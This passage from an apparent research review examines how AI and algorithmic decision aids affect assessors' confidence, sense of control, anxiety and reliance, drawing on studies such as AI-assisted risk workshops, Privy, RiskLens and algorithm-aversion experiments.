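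The confidence question does not specify whether the person would have the assistant next time. Someone might answer 4 because the workshop taught them how to assess risks, or because they expect to have the same help again. Only the first kind of confidence would be useful to an organisation that later withdrew the assistant.

The oversight question matters because people who become comfortable with a product might decide that it needs less watching. The averages don't show this, but the study is too small to rule it out. Based on a rough calculation from the published standard errors (the typical size of the chance error in each average), the true difference for the chatbot could be anywhere from a fall of about 0.5 points to a rise of about 0.6.

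### Why did a longer list of risks go with less anxiety?

Govers and colleagues had five outside raters score every benefit, risk and mitigation. The raters came from a pool of 90 people who worked in law or AI engineering and used AI at least three times a week. For the chatbot, they judged the assisted teams' risks to be slightly more likely and slightly more severe than the other teams' risks. The assisted teams also listed more risks, yet they were less anxious.

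| Number listed | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Medical, with AI | Medical, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Total | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |

One explanation is that the assisted teams had good reason to feel calmer, because they had a better idea of how to reduce the risks. They proposed 44 percent more mitigations for the chatbot, and the raters judged those mitigations more plausible and more effective. One participant no longer saw the risks as "unmanageable or insurmountable". The assistant could also find real incidents, such as romance fraud involving relationship chatbots, which gave teams specific harms to plan for.

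The other explanation is that the assistant made people feel better without giving them good reason to. The chatbot was fictional, and its mitigations were ideas on sticky notes that nobody had built or tested. Yet one participant reported more confidence because the exercise showed that "engineers and developers are trying hard to mitigate potential risks", even though the only developers were participants playing that role.

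Some people also checked the assistant less carefully when they were in a hurry, and one admitted that the team became "less critical of what the tool said". Govers and colleagues noticed that the assistant's risks were mostly about faults in the model, while people's own risks were more often about society and the long term. This difference may also affect how assessors feel, because a list with many technical faults can look easier to fix, even if the product is just as dangerous.

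The medical teams' results partly test the first explanation. With the assistant, they proposed twice as many mitigations, 59 against 29, and the raters judged them more effective. If mitigations calmed people, anxiety should have fallen here too, but it was 2.71 with the assistant and 2.81 without. The 14 people with the assistant may have been unable to tell whether their mitigations would work, since none of them came from health or the life sciences. Their confidence in carrying out an assessment was also very low.

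The chatbot teams' lists changed most in the benefits, which more than doubled, while the medical teams' benefits rose by only 22 percent. The assistant had buttons for generating benefits as well as risks, so the chatbot teams may have come to like the product more partly because they spent more time on its benefits, which would explain why they were more willing to recommend it. This is a guess based on ten teams, and Govers and colleagues report no analysis linking what a team listed to how its members felt.

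A future study could plant a serious flaw in the product description that the obvious mitigations would not fix. If reassurance is well founded, teams that miss the flaw should feel less safe than teams that find it and work out a solution.

### How firm are the workshop results?

The study has several strengths. It compares teams with and without the assistant on the same system, and it accounts for how people felt beforehand. The chatbot teams with and without the assistant also had similar expertise, since eight of the 15 people with it and eight of the 14 without it described themselves as AI experts. But Govers and colleagues do not say whether they assigned people to groups at random.

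The main weakness is that only three chatbot teams had the assistant and only three did not. One persuasive member could calm a whole team, and the analysis does not adjust for this. A standard correction multiplies the variance of an average by:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of people in a team, and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between teams. The chatbot teams had about 4.8 members on average. Nobody has reported ρ for these workshops, but if it were 0.2, the variance would be 1 + 3.8 × 0.2 = 1.76 times as large, and the standard errors would be about a third larger.

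That would be enough to change the conclusions. The difference in confidence is 0.77 points, about 2.1 times its standard error, and researchers usually want a ratio of roughly 2 before they call a result significant. The correction lowers this ratio to 1.6. The ratio for anxiety falls from 2.3 to 1.8, and the ratio for recommendation falls from 2.2 to 1.7. Only the ratio for control stays above 2, falling from 3.7 to 2.8, and with just six teams a careful test would require a ratio higher than 2. These figures are rough because they rest on the assumption that the published averages are independent, but they show how much the conclusions depend on a quantity that the study does not report.

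The brainstorming method may have mattered nearly as much as the assistant. Chatbot teams that used Empathy Mapping reported average control of 3.17 and anxiety of 1.65. Teams that used the other two methods reported control of about 2.5 and anxiety of about 2.1 or 2.2. Only two chatbot teams used each method, so these differences could easily come from who was on each team.

Each feeling also rests on a single question, so an enjoyable session with a new tool could have made every answer a little rosier.

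Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The text says that the assistant helped the medical teams produce 22 percent more ideas, but the counts are 138 with the assistant and 98 without it, which is 41 percent more. The 22 percent figure matches the increase in benefits alone. Part of the 41 percent increase is due to the larger size of the teams with the assistant. Per person, the medical teams with the assistant listed about 11 percent more ideas than those without it, and the chatbot teams with it listed about 39 percent more.

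Govers and colleagues report average control ratings of 1.99 and 2.36 when they divide the medical teams by use of AI, but 3.20 and 3.64 when they divide the same teams by brainstorming method. Both pairs of averages describe the same 25 people, so they can hardly both be right. This makes the apparent lack of an effect on control in the medical case less certain.

Nobody measured whether teams missed important risks, which is the most important gap for safety. The raters scored only what was on the whiteboard, so a team could list 30 plausible risks, score well on every one and still overlook what the chatbot might say to a suicidal user. To detect this, the researchers would have needed a list of the serious risks drawn up in advance, perhaps by specialists or from the record of similar products. Without one, we can't tell whether the calmer teams missed fewer serious risks.

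The assistant also ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025 that newer models now outperform. A stronger model might give the medical teams more useful help. It might also write more convincing suggestions that people without medical training could not check.

### When people rate the aid itself

In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) asked people about an aid of the same name, which helps users assess a new AI product by looking for lessons in past failures. It compares the product with 2,034 recorded incidents on features such as the type of technology, the setting and the intended users, and recommends the five most relevant incidents. For each one, it describes how something similar could happen in the new product, rates the likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, and suggests mitigations. Users can change the ratings.

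The 21 participants were graduate students and researchers with some experience of AI. Each chose or invented a product and drew a diagram of how they would assess its risks. They then explored the tool's recommendations and revised the diagram if their approach had changed. One participant started with technical risks and later added ethical and governance concerns. Another turned a list of risks into a process for ranking them and planning a response.

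Participants' average willingness to recommend RiskLens to colleagues was 4.05 on a five-point scale. This measures approval much more directly than the recommendation question in the workshops, because participants would be recommending the aid itself. They were slightly less willing to use it in their own work (3.86), and agreed less strongly still that their revised approach was better overall (3.62). With so few participants, these differences may be due to chance.

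Participants rated their revised plans higher than their original ones on all 11 qualities in the survey, including completeness, rigour and confidence. Everyone whose confidence changed became more confident, which gave an effect size of 1.00, the maximum. This measure reflects how consistently ratings moved in one direction, not how far. One participant said the first judgement was "just like a gut feeling", while the incident descriptions and sources made the later one feel "more defensible".

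A judgement can be defensible and still be wrong. Real incidents can show that a danger is more than speculation, but they can also make a poor comparison more convincing. One participant found a generated scenario "a little bit disconnected" from the privacy incident behind it. Others pointed out that a past failure might not apply in a country with different laws, or to a company that already had users' consent. These participants were clearly still thinking critically, and the researchers used their objections to add 13 features to the tool.

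The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from spending up to two hours on a plan and then revising it. People usually expect their second draft to be better. The opening survey covered participants' background and the closing survey their experience, so participants may have rated both plans at the end, when they knew which one was supposed to have improved. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent ratings of the plans and cannot attribute the changes to the tool alone.

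Developers also rated an aid favourably in *RiskRAG* (2025), which describes software that writes a risk report about an AI model using similar models' documentation and past incidents. Fifty developers compared its reports with the risk sections of ordinary model cards, the documents that publishers attach to their models. Their task was to write to a manager for permission to use a model to screen job applicants. They rated the generated reports about a point higher on five-point scales for qualities such as coverage of risks and clarity of mitigations.

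In a separate automated test, however, the software recovered only about three quarters of the risks listed in well-documented model cards. Someone reading a clear, well-organised report cannot easily notice what is missing. High coverage ratings therefore need to be checked against a list of risks that the reader did not see.

Counting accepted suggestions has a similar problem. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes an aid for STPA, a structured method of finding hazards in engineered systems, and counts how many of the aid's suggestions an engineer selects as valid. A high number could mean that the suggestions are good or that the engineer is not very critical.

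### Feelings compared with expert ratings

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Privy*, provide the clearest comparison between how assessors feel and how well they do. They randomly assigned 24 people who worked on AI products, none of them privacy specialists, to one of two tools for assessing privacy risks. Both tools led users through the same steps, from describing the product to listing risks and planning mitigations. One used GPT-4.1 to suggest risks and ask questions about possible mitigations, while the other was a written template with no AI. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the reports without knowing which tool had been used.

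| | With AI | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: relevance of risks (1–6) | 5.09 | 4.06 |
| Experts: severity of risks (1–6) | 5.46 | 4.49 |
| Experts: mitigations address the risks (1–6) | 4.37 | 3.35 |
| Users: usability of the tool (0–100) | 76.0 | 75.6 |

The experts saw a large improvement with AI, but users rated the two tools about equally usable and did not rate either as significantly more useful. This is partly because each person tried only one tool and couldn't compare the two. With 12 people in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate difference. Even so, an organisation that relied on users' ratings to choose between the tools would have had no reason to prefer the better one.

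Users were also more satisfied with their mitigations than the experts were. Across both tools, users considered their plans effective for 56 of the 72 risks, or 78 percent. Experts rated the plans' effectiveness 3.86 out of 6 on average, between "slightly disagree" and "slightly agree". The two figures are not on the same scale, but they suggest that people without specialist knowledge can be too easily satisfied that they have dealt with a risk. This makes it more plausible that the chatbot teams' calm was unearned.

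People can have such feelings without AI. One person who had used the template felt "more confident that we have a solution here" and thought that setting out risks and solutions together "gives you more control over the problem". A structured exercise may be reassuring in itself, which is another reason to be careful with the RiskLens results. The structure cannot fully explain the chatbot results, because the teams without AI also followed a set process.

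Several people who had the AI version tried to protect their own judgement. One wrote down ideas before looking at the suggestions, to avoid bias, and another paused to check that the most important risks were already on the list. Workshop participants did the same, and one recalled that nobody wanted to use the assistant "until we'd come up with our own ideas first". Lee and colleagues also designed the tool to make careless acceptance harder. Users had to rate a suggested risk's relevance and severity before adding it, and for mitigations the tool gave them questions instead of answers.

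After using one of the two tools, 10 of the 24 people saw more risks in the product or fewer benefits. The researchers do not report whether this was more common with AI. Still, a risk assessment aid does not always make people more comfortable with the product. The privacy tools concentrated on risks and mitigations, while the workshop chatbot also helped teams think of benefits, which may partly explain why those teams came away reassured.

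## What makes people feel in control of a decision aid, and does that change how they use it?

People are much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting aid if they can change its answers, even by a tiny amount. Whether they then make better decisions depends largely on what they would have done without the aid. The evidence that control increases trust is weaker, and in several of the main experiments, participants were never asked how much control they felt.

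A user can have control over how an aid works, over the final answer, or over when the aid gives its advice. *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* uses the term *process control* for a say in how the tool is developed, and *outcome control* for the ability to appeal or modify its predictions. A supervisor has process control if they help choose the facts behind a risk score, and outcome control if they can send an investigator despite a low score. Workshop teams gained control over timing when their AI assistant began to wait until someone asked for help.

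### Forecasts that people can adjust

The best-known experiments on outcome control are in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016). In the first, 288 people in a university laboratory used nine facts about each of 20 real high school students to predict the students' percentile ranks on a standardised maths test. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts, and the researchers told participants that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Accurate forecasts earned a bonus of up to $5.

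Before they started, three groups had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own. The groups differed only in what they could do with the model's forecasts if they chose them.

| What people could do with the model's 20 forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% |
| Replace up to 10 of them | 73% |
| Adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |

People who could make changes also had smaller errors and earned more, because more of them used the model.

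The second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how much freedom to adjust a model's forecasts people needed before they would choose to use it. When they could change nothing, 47 percent chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, the shares were 71, 71 and 68 percent. Even the 2-percentile limit raised acceptance by 21 percentage points, although such small adjustments could hardly affect the result. People who chose the model under that limit moved its forecasts by 1.33 percentiles on average, compared with a typical error of 17.5.

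In the third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned each of 818 people a method for making ten forecasts, then asked how they felt about it. People who could adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied than those who had to accept them, and those who could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those who could change them freely. People who could make adjustments were only slightly more confident that their method had performed well, and the difference was not statistically significant.

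Everyone then learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for ten more forecasts. Of the people who could adjust the model earlier, 30 percent chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12 percent of those who had been forced to accept it. This may be partly because people who made adjustments had seen their own forecasts go wrong, while the others had seen only the model's errors.

The effect also occurs with human forecasters. In a further experiment, the option to adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share of people who chose an algorithm's forecasts from 46 to 69 percent, and the share who chose another person's from 21 to 41 percent. People may dislike committing in advance to any judgement other than their own.

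Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily more. They infer this from people's choices, because they didn't ask about perceived control in the main experiments. Participants might instead have expected to earn more by correcting the model's mistakes, although a 2-percentile adjustment could add little to anyone's bonus.

In *Trust and Algorithmic Decision Making*, a small student project, Nguyen (2023) did ask people about control. The 120 participants imagined systems such as a self-driving car or a spell checker. On a five-point scale, they rated their control at 2.13 when the system allowed no human input, 3.87 when it allowed some and 4.16 when it allowed a lot. Trust was also lower with no input, but did not differ significantly between some and a lot. The scenarios were imaginary, but the pattern fits the forecasting results,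 because most of the increase in perceived control came from having any input at all.

### Do the results replicate?

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the basic experiment with 280 people and a different task, predicting hourly bike rentals. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. When people could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 50 bikes, 73.9 percent chose to use the model, compared with 51.1 percent when they could not adjust the forecasts. The gain of about 23 points is close to the 21 to 24 points in the second experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues.

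Half of the participants also saw charts of how the model used the weather, the time of day and other facts. The charts made little difference to whether people used the model, which 63.9 percent of those who saw them did, compared with 60.2 percent of those who did not. Understanding an aid is therefore different from having a say in its answers, and only having a say clearly mattered here. But participants saw the charts just once, before they began, and the researchers did not check whether anyone studied them. The researchers estimate that they would have needed about 1,300 people to detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed.

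In another replication, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) recruited people from Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Their results only partly confirmed the benefit of outcome control, and they note that such experiments are difficult to reproduce.

They also tested two forms of process control. People became more willing to use the model when they could choose the type of algorithm that would learn from the data, but not when they could change which facts it used. Giving people both process and outcome control worked no better than giving them one alone. This is consistent with people mainly wanting some say and gaining little from a second form of control, but that would not explain why letting them change the facts did not help.

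According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), business forecasters who have process control, meaning they can choose a model and its settings, may be more satisfied and make fewer adjustments afterwards. They do not always find the best model, but they are often good at avoiding the worst. An agency could therefore let experienced staff reject poor tools before it buys one, instead of relying on them to correct the tool's scores every day.

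### When a welcome adjustment makes the forecast worse

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found that the option to adjust forecasts made people more willing to use an algorithm but slightly less accurate. The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, did the same maths-test task. They chose between advice from an algorithm and advice from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the advice unchanged, while the other could alter it as much as they liked.

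People chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time when they could change nothing, and the option to adjust raised this by 7 percentage points. The option also raised people's confidence in their own final forecasts from 41 to 48 out of 100, but their average error grew from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

Participants changed the algorithm's forecasts 63 percent of the time, but they changed the least accurate ones slightly less often. They adjusted 60 percent of forecasts that were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64 percent of those closer to the truth, and their changes to the worst forecasts were smaller. They had only the facts that the algorithm had already used, so nothing on the screen showed which students it had badly misjudged. This lack of information does not explain why they corrected the large errors less.

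Suppose a user looks at five forecasts and moves each by 5 percentiles in whichever direction feels right.

| Student | Model's forecast | User's forecast | Actual result | Model's error | User's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 55 | 80 | 20 | 25 |
| B | 45 | 40 | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| C | 70 | 75 | 52 | 18 | 23 |
| D | 35 | 40 | 50 | 15 | 10 |
| E | 50 | 55 | 52 | 2 | 3 |
| **Average** | | | | **14.0** | **14.2** |

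Two changes help and two hurt, so they cancel out. The remaining difference comes from student E, whose forecast was so close that moving it 5 points in either direction would have made it worse. The user may still be pleased, perhaps rating the process 4 out of 5 instead of 3, because every change seemed sensible and two were clear improvements.

The general rule is easiest to see with squared errors. If e is the model's error and a is the user's adjustment, then:

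average of (e + a)² = average of e² + 2 × average of ea + average of a²

If users cannot tell where the model is wrong, their adjustments are unrelated to its errors, and the average squared error grows by the average squared adjustment. If the model's typical error is 20 and the typical adjustment is 5, the new typical error is √(400 + 25), or about 20.6. Adjustments help only if they move the estimate towards the truth often enough to offset this increase.

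Yet Dietvorst and colleagues found that adjustable forecasts improved accuracy overall. The two results are compatible because people who rejected the model had different alternatives. In the original experiments, they had to rely on their own judgement, which was much less accurate. In the second round of the third experiment, people who used only their own judgement were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged, 17.9 for those who adjusted it within the 10-percentile limit, and 20.3 for those who adjusted it without a limit. In Zurich, people who rejected the algorithm got equally good advice from someone else, so persuading more of them to use it did not improve accuracy.

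Letting people adjust a model's forecasts can reduce the average error even if the adjustments make those forecasts slightly worse, because more people then use the model. Suppose that unaided forecasts are off by 20 percentiles, the model's forecasts by 14.0, and adjusted forecasts by 14.2. If the option to adjust raises acceptance from 47 to 70 percent, the average error across everyone falls from 0.47 × 14.0 + 0.53 × 20 = 17.2 to 0.70 × 14.2 + 0.30 × 20 = 15.9. If everyone has to use the model anyway, allowing adjustments raises the error from 14.0 to 14.2.

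Many assessors are closer to the second case, because their employer has decided that they will see a score. Control can then improve their decisions only if they have information the aid lacks. For example, the Colorado tool does not use the new allegation, so a worker who has heard it may have good reason to depart far from the score. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits on adjustments may not help when people have important information of their own.

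### The illusion of control

In 1975, the psychologist Ellen Langer described an *illusion of control*, in which people expect to influence an outcome that depends on chance. In one of Langer's experiments, people who had picked their own lottery ticket asked for much more money to sell it than people who had been handed one. Picking a ticket felt like using a skill, although it could not affect the draw.

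Adjusting a forecast by up to 2 percentiles is not quite an illusion of control, because people knew about the limit and their changes did alter the forecast. It would be an illusion only if they believed that their changes made the forecast noticeably better. The third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues gives some evidence that they did not believe this, because people who had adjusted the model rated its accuracy more highly relative to their own than people who had not. The students in Zurich are a better example of the illusion, since they became more confident as their forecasts became less accurate.

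A hiring experiment more closely resembled Langer's lottery. In *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* (Zysk, Markus and colleagues, 2026), 181 people rated how well three fictional applicants suited a job, saw a recommendation from what they thought was an AI system, and then gave a final rating. One group could first tell the system how much weight to give to qualities such as work experience, and whether to consider the applicants' photos. These settings did not affect the recommendations, which the researchers had written in advance.

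The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final rating − first rating) / (advice − first rating)

Someone who starts at 60, receives a recommendation of 80 and finishes at 65 gives the advice a weight of 5/20, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely.

| What people believed about the recommendation | Average weight of advice |
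|---|---|
| It came from an AI system | 0.06 |
| It came from an AI system that used their settings | 0.30 |
| It came from a colleague who had used an AI system | 0.25 |
| It came from an AI system, and an experienced colleague had verified it | 0.33 |

Only the last group differed significantly from the first after correction for multiple comparisons. This does not show that a colleague's check works better than personal settings, because 0.33 and 0.30 are almost the same, and the direct-control group did not differ significantly from either group with a colleague. The result for the dummy settings is suggestive, and a larger study might confirm it. But Zysk and colleagues did not ask how much control people felt, so they cannot show that an illusion of control caused it.

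If dummy settings do make people follow advice more closely, a supplier could use them to make an aid more popular without making it better. Believing that a colleague has verified the advice is similarly risky. Nobody had checked these recommendations, and a team may miss an obvious mistake if each person assumes that someone else has checked.

### When the aid speaks first

People may also have less influence over a decision than they think if they see the aid's answer before forming their own. In the first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, a fourth group saw the model's forecast for each student before giving their own, and could depart from it as much as they wished. Their forecasts differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for people who didn't see the model's forecasts. The group that saw them had probably used them as a starting point. In this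 case that helped, because the model was more accurate than they were.

The order in which the aid and the person give their judgements matters more when the aid is wrong. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. RisCanvi gives its assessment first, and the official then presses one button to confirm it or another to modify it. The researchers suspect that this makes officials more likely to go along with the system, because they never have to state their own judgement.

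An agency could instead ask for the official's judgement before showing the score. The hiring experiment used this order, and even the group that followed the recommendations most closely moved only a third of the way towards them. Zysk and colleagues point to earlier research in which people gave algorithmic advice much more weight when they saw it before deciding. Asking people to judge first therefore protects their independence, but may lead them to give good advice too little weight. Neither experiment tested whether the order changes how much control people feel.

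### Does control increase trust?

The evidence on trust is mixed. *Trust and Perceived Control in Burnout Support Chatbots* (Degachi, Al Owayyed and Tielman, 2023) describes a study in which students and recent graduates talked to a chatbot that suggested three goals for dealing with stress, one relevant and two deliberately irrelevant. Everyone could accept or reject a goal, but only one group could also correct it.

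The option to correct goals did not clearly increase perceived control. The researchers compared 11 people who had the option with 12 who did not. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better one explanation predicts the data than another, was 0.985, so the data fitted about equally well whether or not the option had an effect. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed an effect. The chatbot also often misunderstood what people wrote, which may have made everyone feel less in control.

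Among all participants with complete answers, those who felt more in control were more likely to believe that the chatbot cared about their wellbeing, with a correlation of 0.45. The correlation was 0.29 with belief in its competence and 0.22 with general trust, and the evidence for both was weak. These correlations don't show which came first, so people may have felt in control because they thought the chatbot meant well.

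Earlier findings are also mixed. Degachi and colleagues describe research on unmanned vehicles and on software that sorts texts by topic, in which people trusted a system more when they could correct it. They may have trusted the text-sorting software too much. In another experiment, people who corrected a simulated face-detection system trusted it less, even when it improved afterwards. This may be because correcting a mistake makes it more memorable. Lower trust isn't necessarily a failure of the design, because it is useful if the aid is unreliable.

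Both the chatbot and the hiring system left the final decision to the user from the start. Zysk and colleagues suggest that people in their basic group may already have felt they had plenty of control. This could explain why extra control has a large effect in forecasting experiments, where people otherwise give up the decision entirely, but a less certain effect with decision aids.

### How much is control worth to people?

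Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) had people weigh control against results in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*. In three experiments with about 210 participants each, people chose between an algorithm and a human expert. The algorithm or expert either gave advice that the participant could reject or made the decision automatically. The expected profit was 3 or 21 percent for investments, and the chance of a good match was 75 or 95 percent for dating. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in people's preferences each feature explained.

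| Feature | Investing (imagined) | Investing £1 of real money | Dating (imagined) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's results | 25.5% | 24.8% | 10.1% |
| Human's results | 20.1% | 21.4% | 7.5% |
| Control with the algorithm | 1.4% | 0.5% | 14.8% |
| Control with the human | 2.0% | Under 0.1% | 13.3% |

Control had a small effect on imagined investments and no significant effect when people invested real money. For dating, control mattered more than accuracy. People may want control when only they can judge whether the result is good, but be happy to give it up when success is measured in money.

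These percentages depend on the options the researchers offered. A profit of 21 percent instead of 3 is a large reward for giving up control, and a choice between 9 and 10 percent would probably have made control look more important. The real investment was also only £1, so participants had little to fear from an automatic decision.

Risk assessment differs from both situations because a child-protection worker does not benefit from a good decision but may be blamed for a bad one. Workers could therefore value control more, because it lets them act on a serious worry, or less, because they could more easily disown a decision made by a machine. The experiments on money and dating cannot show which is true.

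### Citizens who feel they have lost control

Members of the public can feel less in control when a government uses AI, even if they like the results. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked people in the United Kingdom to read short descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. In some descriptions people did the work, and in others the government used AI. The researchers varied the descriptions at random and registered their predictions in advance.

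When a description emphasised that AI made a government service more efficient, people trusted the government more but felt they had less control. Trust and perceived control both fell sharply when the description instead drew attention to one of three problems: nobody could easily understand the AI's decisions, the government could not easily go back to working without it, or citizens had no clear way to challenge it. The pattern was similar for tax, welfare and bail. A survey that asked only about trust would have missed the loss of perceived control when efficiency was emphasised.

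Assessors may react differently from citizens because a caseworker can override a decision aid, while a citizen applying for benefits cannot override the AI. The questions also differ, since citizens were thinking about their influence over government, not about a score on a screen. An aid might even increase a caseworker's sense of control by bringing order to a confusing file.

But assessors can face the same three problems. The Colorado tool does not explain its scores, and Allegheny's call screeners cannot correct a score that looks wrong. An agency that stops training people to assess cases without the tool would also find it hard to give the tool up. Assessors in these conditions might come to feel much as the citizens did, although they would still have the formal right to decide.

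## Does anxiety make assessors more careful or more dependent?

Anxiety can make an assessor rely more or less on a decision aid, depending largely on what the assessor is anxious about. In one set of experiments, people who were reminded of something frightening took more advice and were worse at telling good advice from bad, although the data are in doubt. In surveys, people who are anxious about AI trust it less. Very little research tests whether anxious assessors catch more of an aid's mistakes.

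Suppose a child-protection supervisor hears an alarming report about a child whose risk score is only 4. The supervisor may worry that the child could be hurt, which makes a second opinion more attractive. They may worry about the technology because they do not understand how the tool arrived at 4, and so find its opinion less attractive. Or they may worry about being blamed if the decision goes wrong, and the effect of that worry depends on which mistake they expect others to punish more.

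### Anxious people and human advisers

The best-known experiments on anxiety and advice are in *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012), which is also a chapter of Brooks's thesis, *Worry at Work* (2013). In the first of eight experiments, 102 students guessed the weights of three strangers from photographs. They then watched either an anxiety-inducing clip of a climbing accident or a neutral clip of fish on a reef. Before guessing again for a small bonus, they could ask to see another participant's estimates. In the anxious group, 90 percent asked, compared with 72 percent in the neutral group. Among those who asked, the anxious group moved 55 percent of the way towards the adviser's estimate and the neutral group 39 percent.

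The researchers found the same pattern with other sources of anxiety. In one experiment, people listened to the theme from *Psycho* while they tried to solve a maths problem that was too hard for the time allowed. A note, supposedly from an earlier participant, told them which answer to choose. In the anxious group, 27 of 40 people followed the note, compared with 16 of 39 in a group that listened to Handel. Anger had the opposite effect. People who had watched a clip of a man being treated unfairly took less advice than people in a neutral mood.

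Gino and colleagues explain the results by arguing that anxious people lose confidence in their own judgement, so they give more weight to someone else's. The researchers also tested whether anxious people take advice because they cannot think clearly. Anxious participants did worse on a task where they typed the colour of a word's letters when the word named a different colour. But their results on this task did not predict how much advice they took, while their confidence did. The printed results of one experiment fit the explanation poorly. Anxious people are described as less confident, but the averages are 3.62 for the anxious group and 3.00 for the neutral group.

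The later experiments tested whether people could tell good advice from bad. In one, participants guessed the value of coins in a jar and then saw estimates from an adviser described as accurate either 80 or 50 percent of the time. In another, they learned that the adviser would earn money either when their guesses were accurate or when they were too high. The table shows the average weight of advice, measured from 0 to 1 as in the hiring experiment.

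| What people knew about the adviser | Neutral people | Anxious people |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate 80% of the time | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Accurate 50% of the time | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Paid when the participant was accurate | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Paid when the participant guessed too high | 0.15 | 0.61 |

Neutral people gave much less weight to the less accurate adviser and to the one with a conflict of interest, while anxious people made almost no distinction between advisers. The result was statistically significant for accuracy but fell just short of significance for conflicts of interest in the full sample. In a further experiment, people rated the quality of estimates on a seven-point scale. Neutral people rated reasonable estimates 5.44 and unreasonable ones 3.86, while anxious people rated them 5.56 and 5.29.

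Losing this sensitivity would matter because people normally depend on it. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets and found that information suggesting the advice was good was the only unique predictor of how much weight people gave the advice.

Taking more advice can improve a judgment, however. People tend to give advice too little weight, and when they and their adviser are equally well informed, the weight should usually be about 0.5. With good advisers, the anxious groups were closer to this than the neutral groups. Suppose a jar holds $18, a person's first guess is $10, and a good adviser says $20. A weight of 0.34 gives a final guess of $13.40, and a weight of 0.56 gives $15.60, which is closer to the true amount. But if the jar holds $10 and a poor adviser says $20, a weight of 0.11 gives $11.10, while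 a weight of 0.60 gives $16. An anxious assessor with a good aid might therefore make better decisions on average but miss more of the aid's errors.

There is also a serious question about the data. Seadle's *The Many Co-Authors Project* describes how an accusation of academic fraud over an article by Francesca Gino led one co-author to audit their joint papers. Gino has denied committing fraud. These concerns led to an online project, Many Co-Authors, which asked Gino's 143 co-authors where the data in their joint articles came from and published the answers without checking them. Brooks and Schweitzer, her co-authors on this paper, both told the project that Gino was involved in collecting the data for five of the eight experiments, and that they had never had the raw data for those five. Neither has the data needed to reproduce any of the eight. The results may still be right, but they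 need independent replication before anyone bases a policy on them.

### Would anxious people also follow an algorithm?

The advisers in all eight experiments were supposedly human, so the results may not apply to risk scores. In a separate study, described in Brown University's *Anxiety impairs judgment in social situations, study finds* (2020), most people withdrew from partners who became less trustworthy, but people with significant anxiety kept trusting them. When the researchers had people bet on a slot machine whose payouts changed in the same way as the partners' behaviour, both groups bet too much, according to PsyPost's *Individuals with anxiety have trouble learning from exploitative partners in trust scenarios*. Anxious people's difficulty may therefore be partly about judging other people. If so, it would not necessarily make them worse at judging software.

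Gino and colleagues made people anxious with films, music and memories unrelated to the task, because such feelings give people no good reason to change their guesses. A supervisor's fear for a child, by contrast, may reflect something in the caller's account that the score leaves out, so treating it as a mere distortion could mean ignoring evidence.

In research on how people use algorithms, high stakes are the closest thing to anxiety about the case, and the results are mixed. People reject algorithms more often when a decision has more serious consequences, which suggests that worry about a case could lead to under-reliance. But *Raising the Stakes* (2024) reports that pressure to perform improved decisions made with AI advice. Pressure and anxiety often go together, but someone can try harder for a bonus without being worried. A direct test would make some people anxious, give everyone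 advice from an algorithm that is sometimes wrong, and compare how often each group follows the wrong advice.

### Anxiety about the technology

Pal, Chua and Banerjee (2023), in *Examining Trust and Willingness to Accept AI Recommendation Systems*, surveyed 313 people who had invested in the stock market. They measured AI anxiety with statements such as "I would feel apprehensive about using AI recommendation systems". More anxious people trusted AI less, with a standardised coefficient of −0.19. Among people with the same general attitude to AI and the same view of its accuracy, those who were one standard deviation more anxious (a typical difference between people) trusted AI about 0.19 standard deviations less on average.

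Trust in turn had a coefficient of 0.54 with willingness to accept AI recommendations. Multiplying this by the coefficient between anxiety and trust gives −0.10, so the link from anxiety to willingness through trust is weak. Shared-method bias may have inflated both coefficients, because they come from a single questionnaire. The survey recorded what investors said they would accept but did not record any investments.

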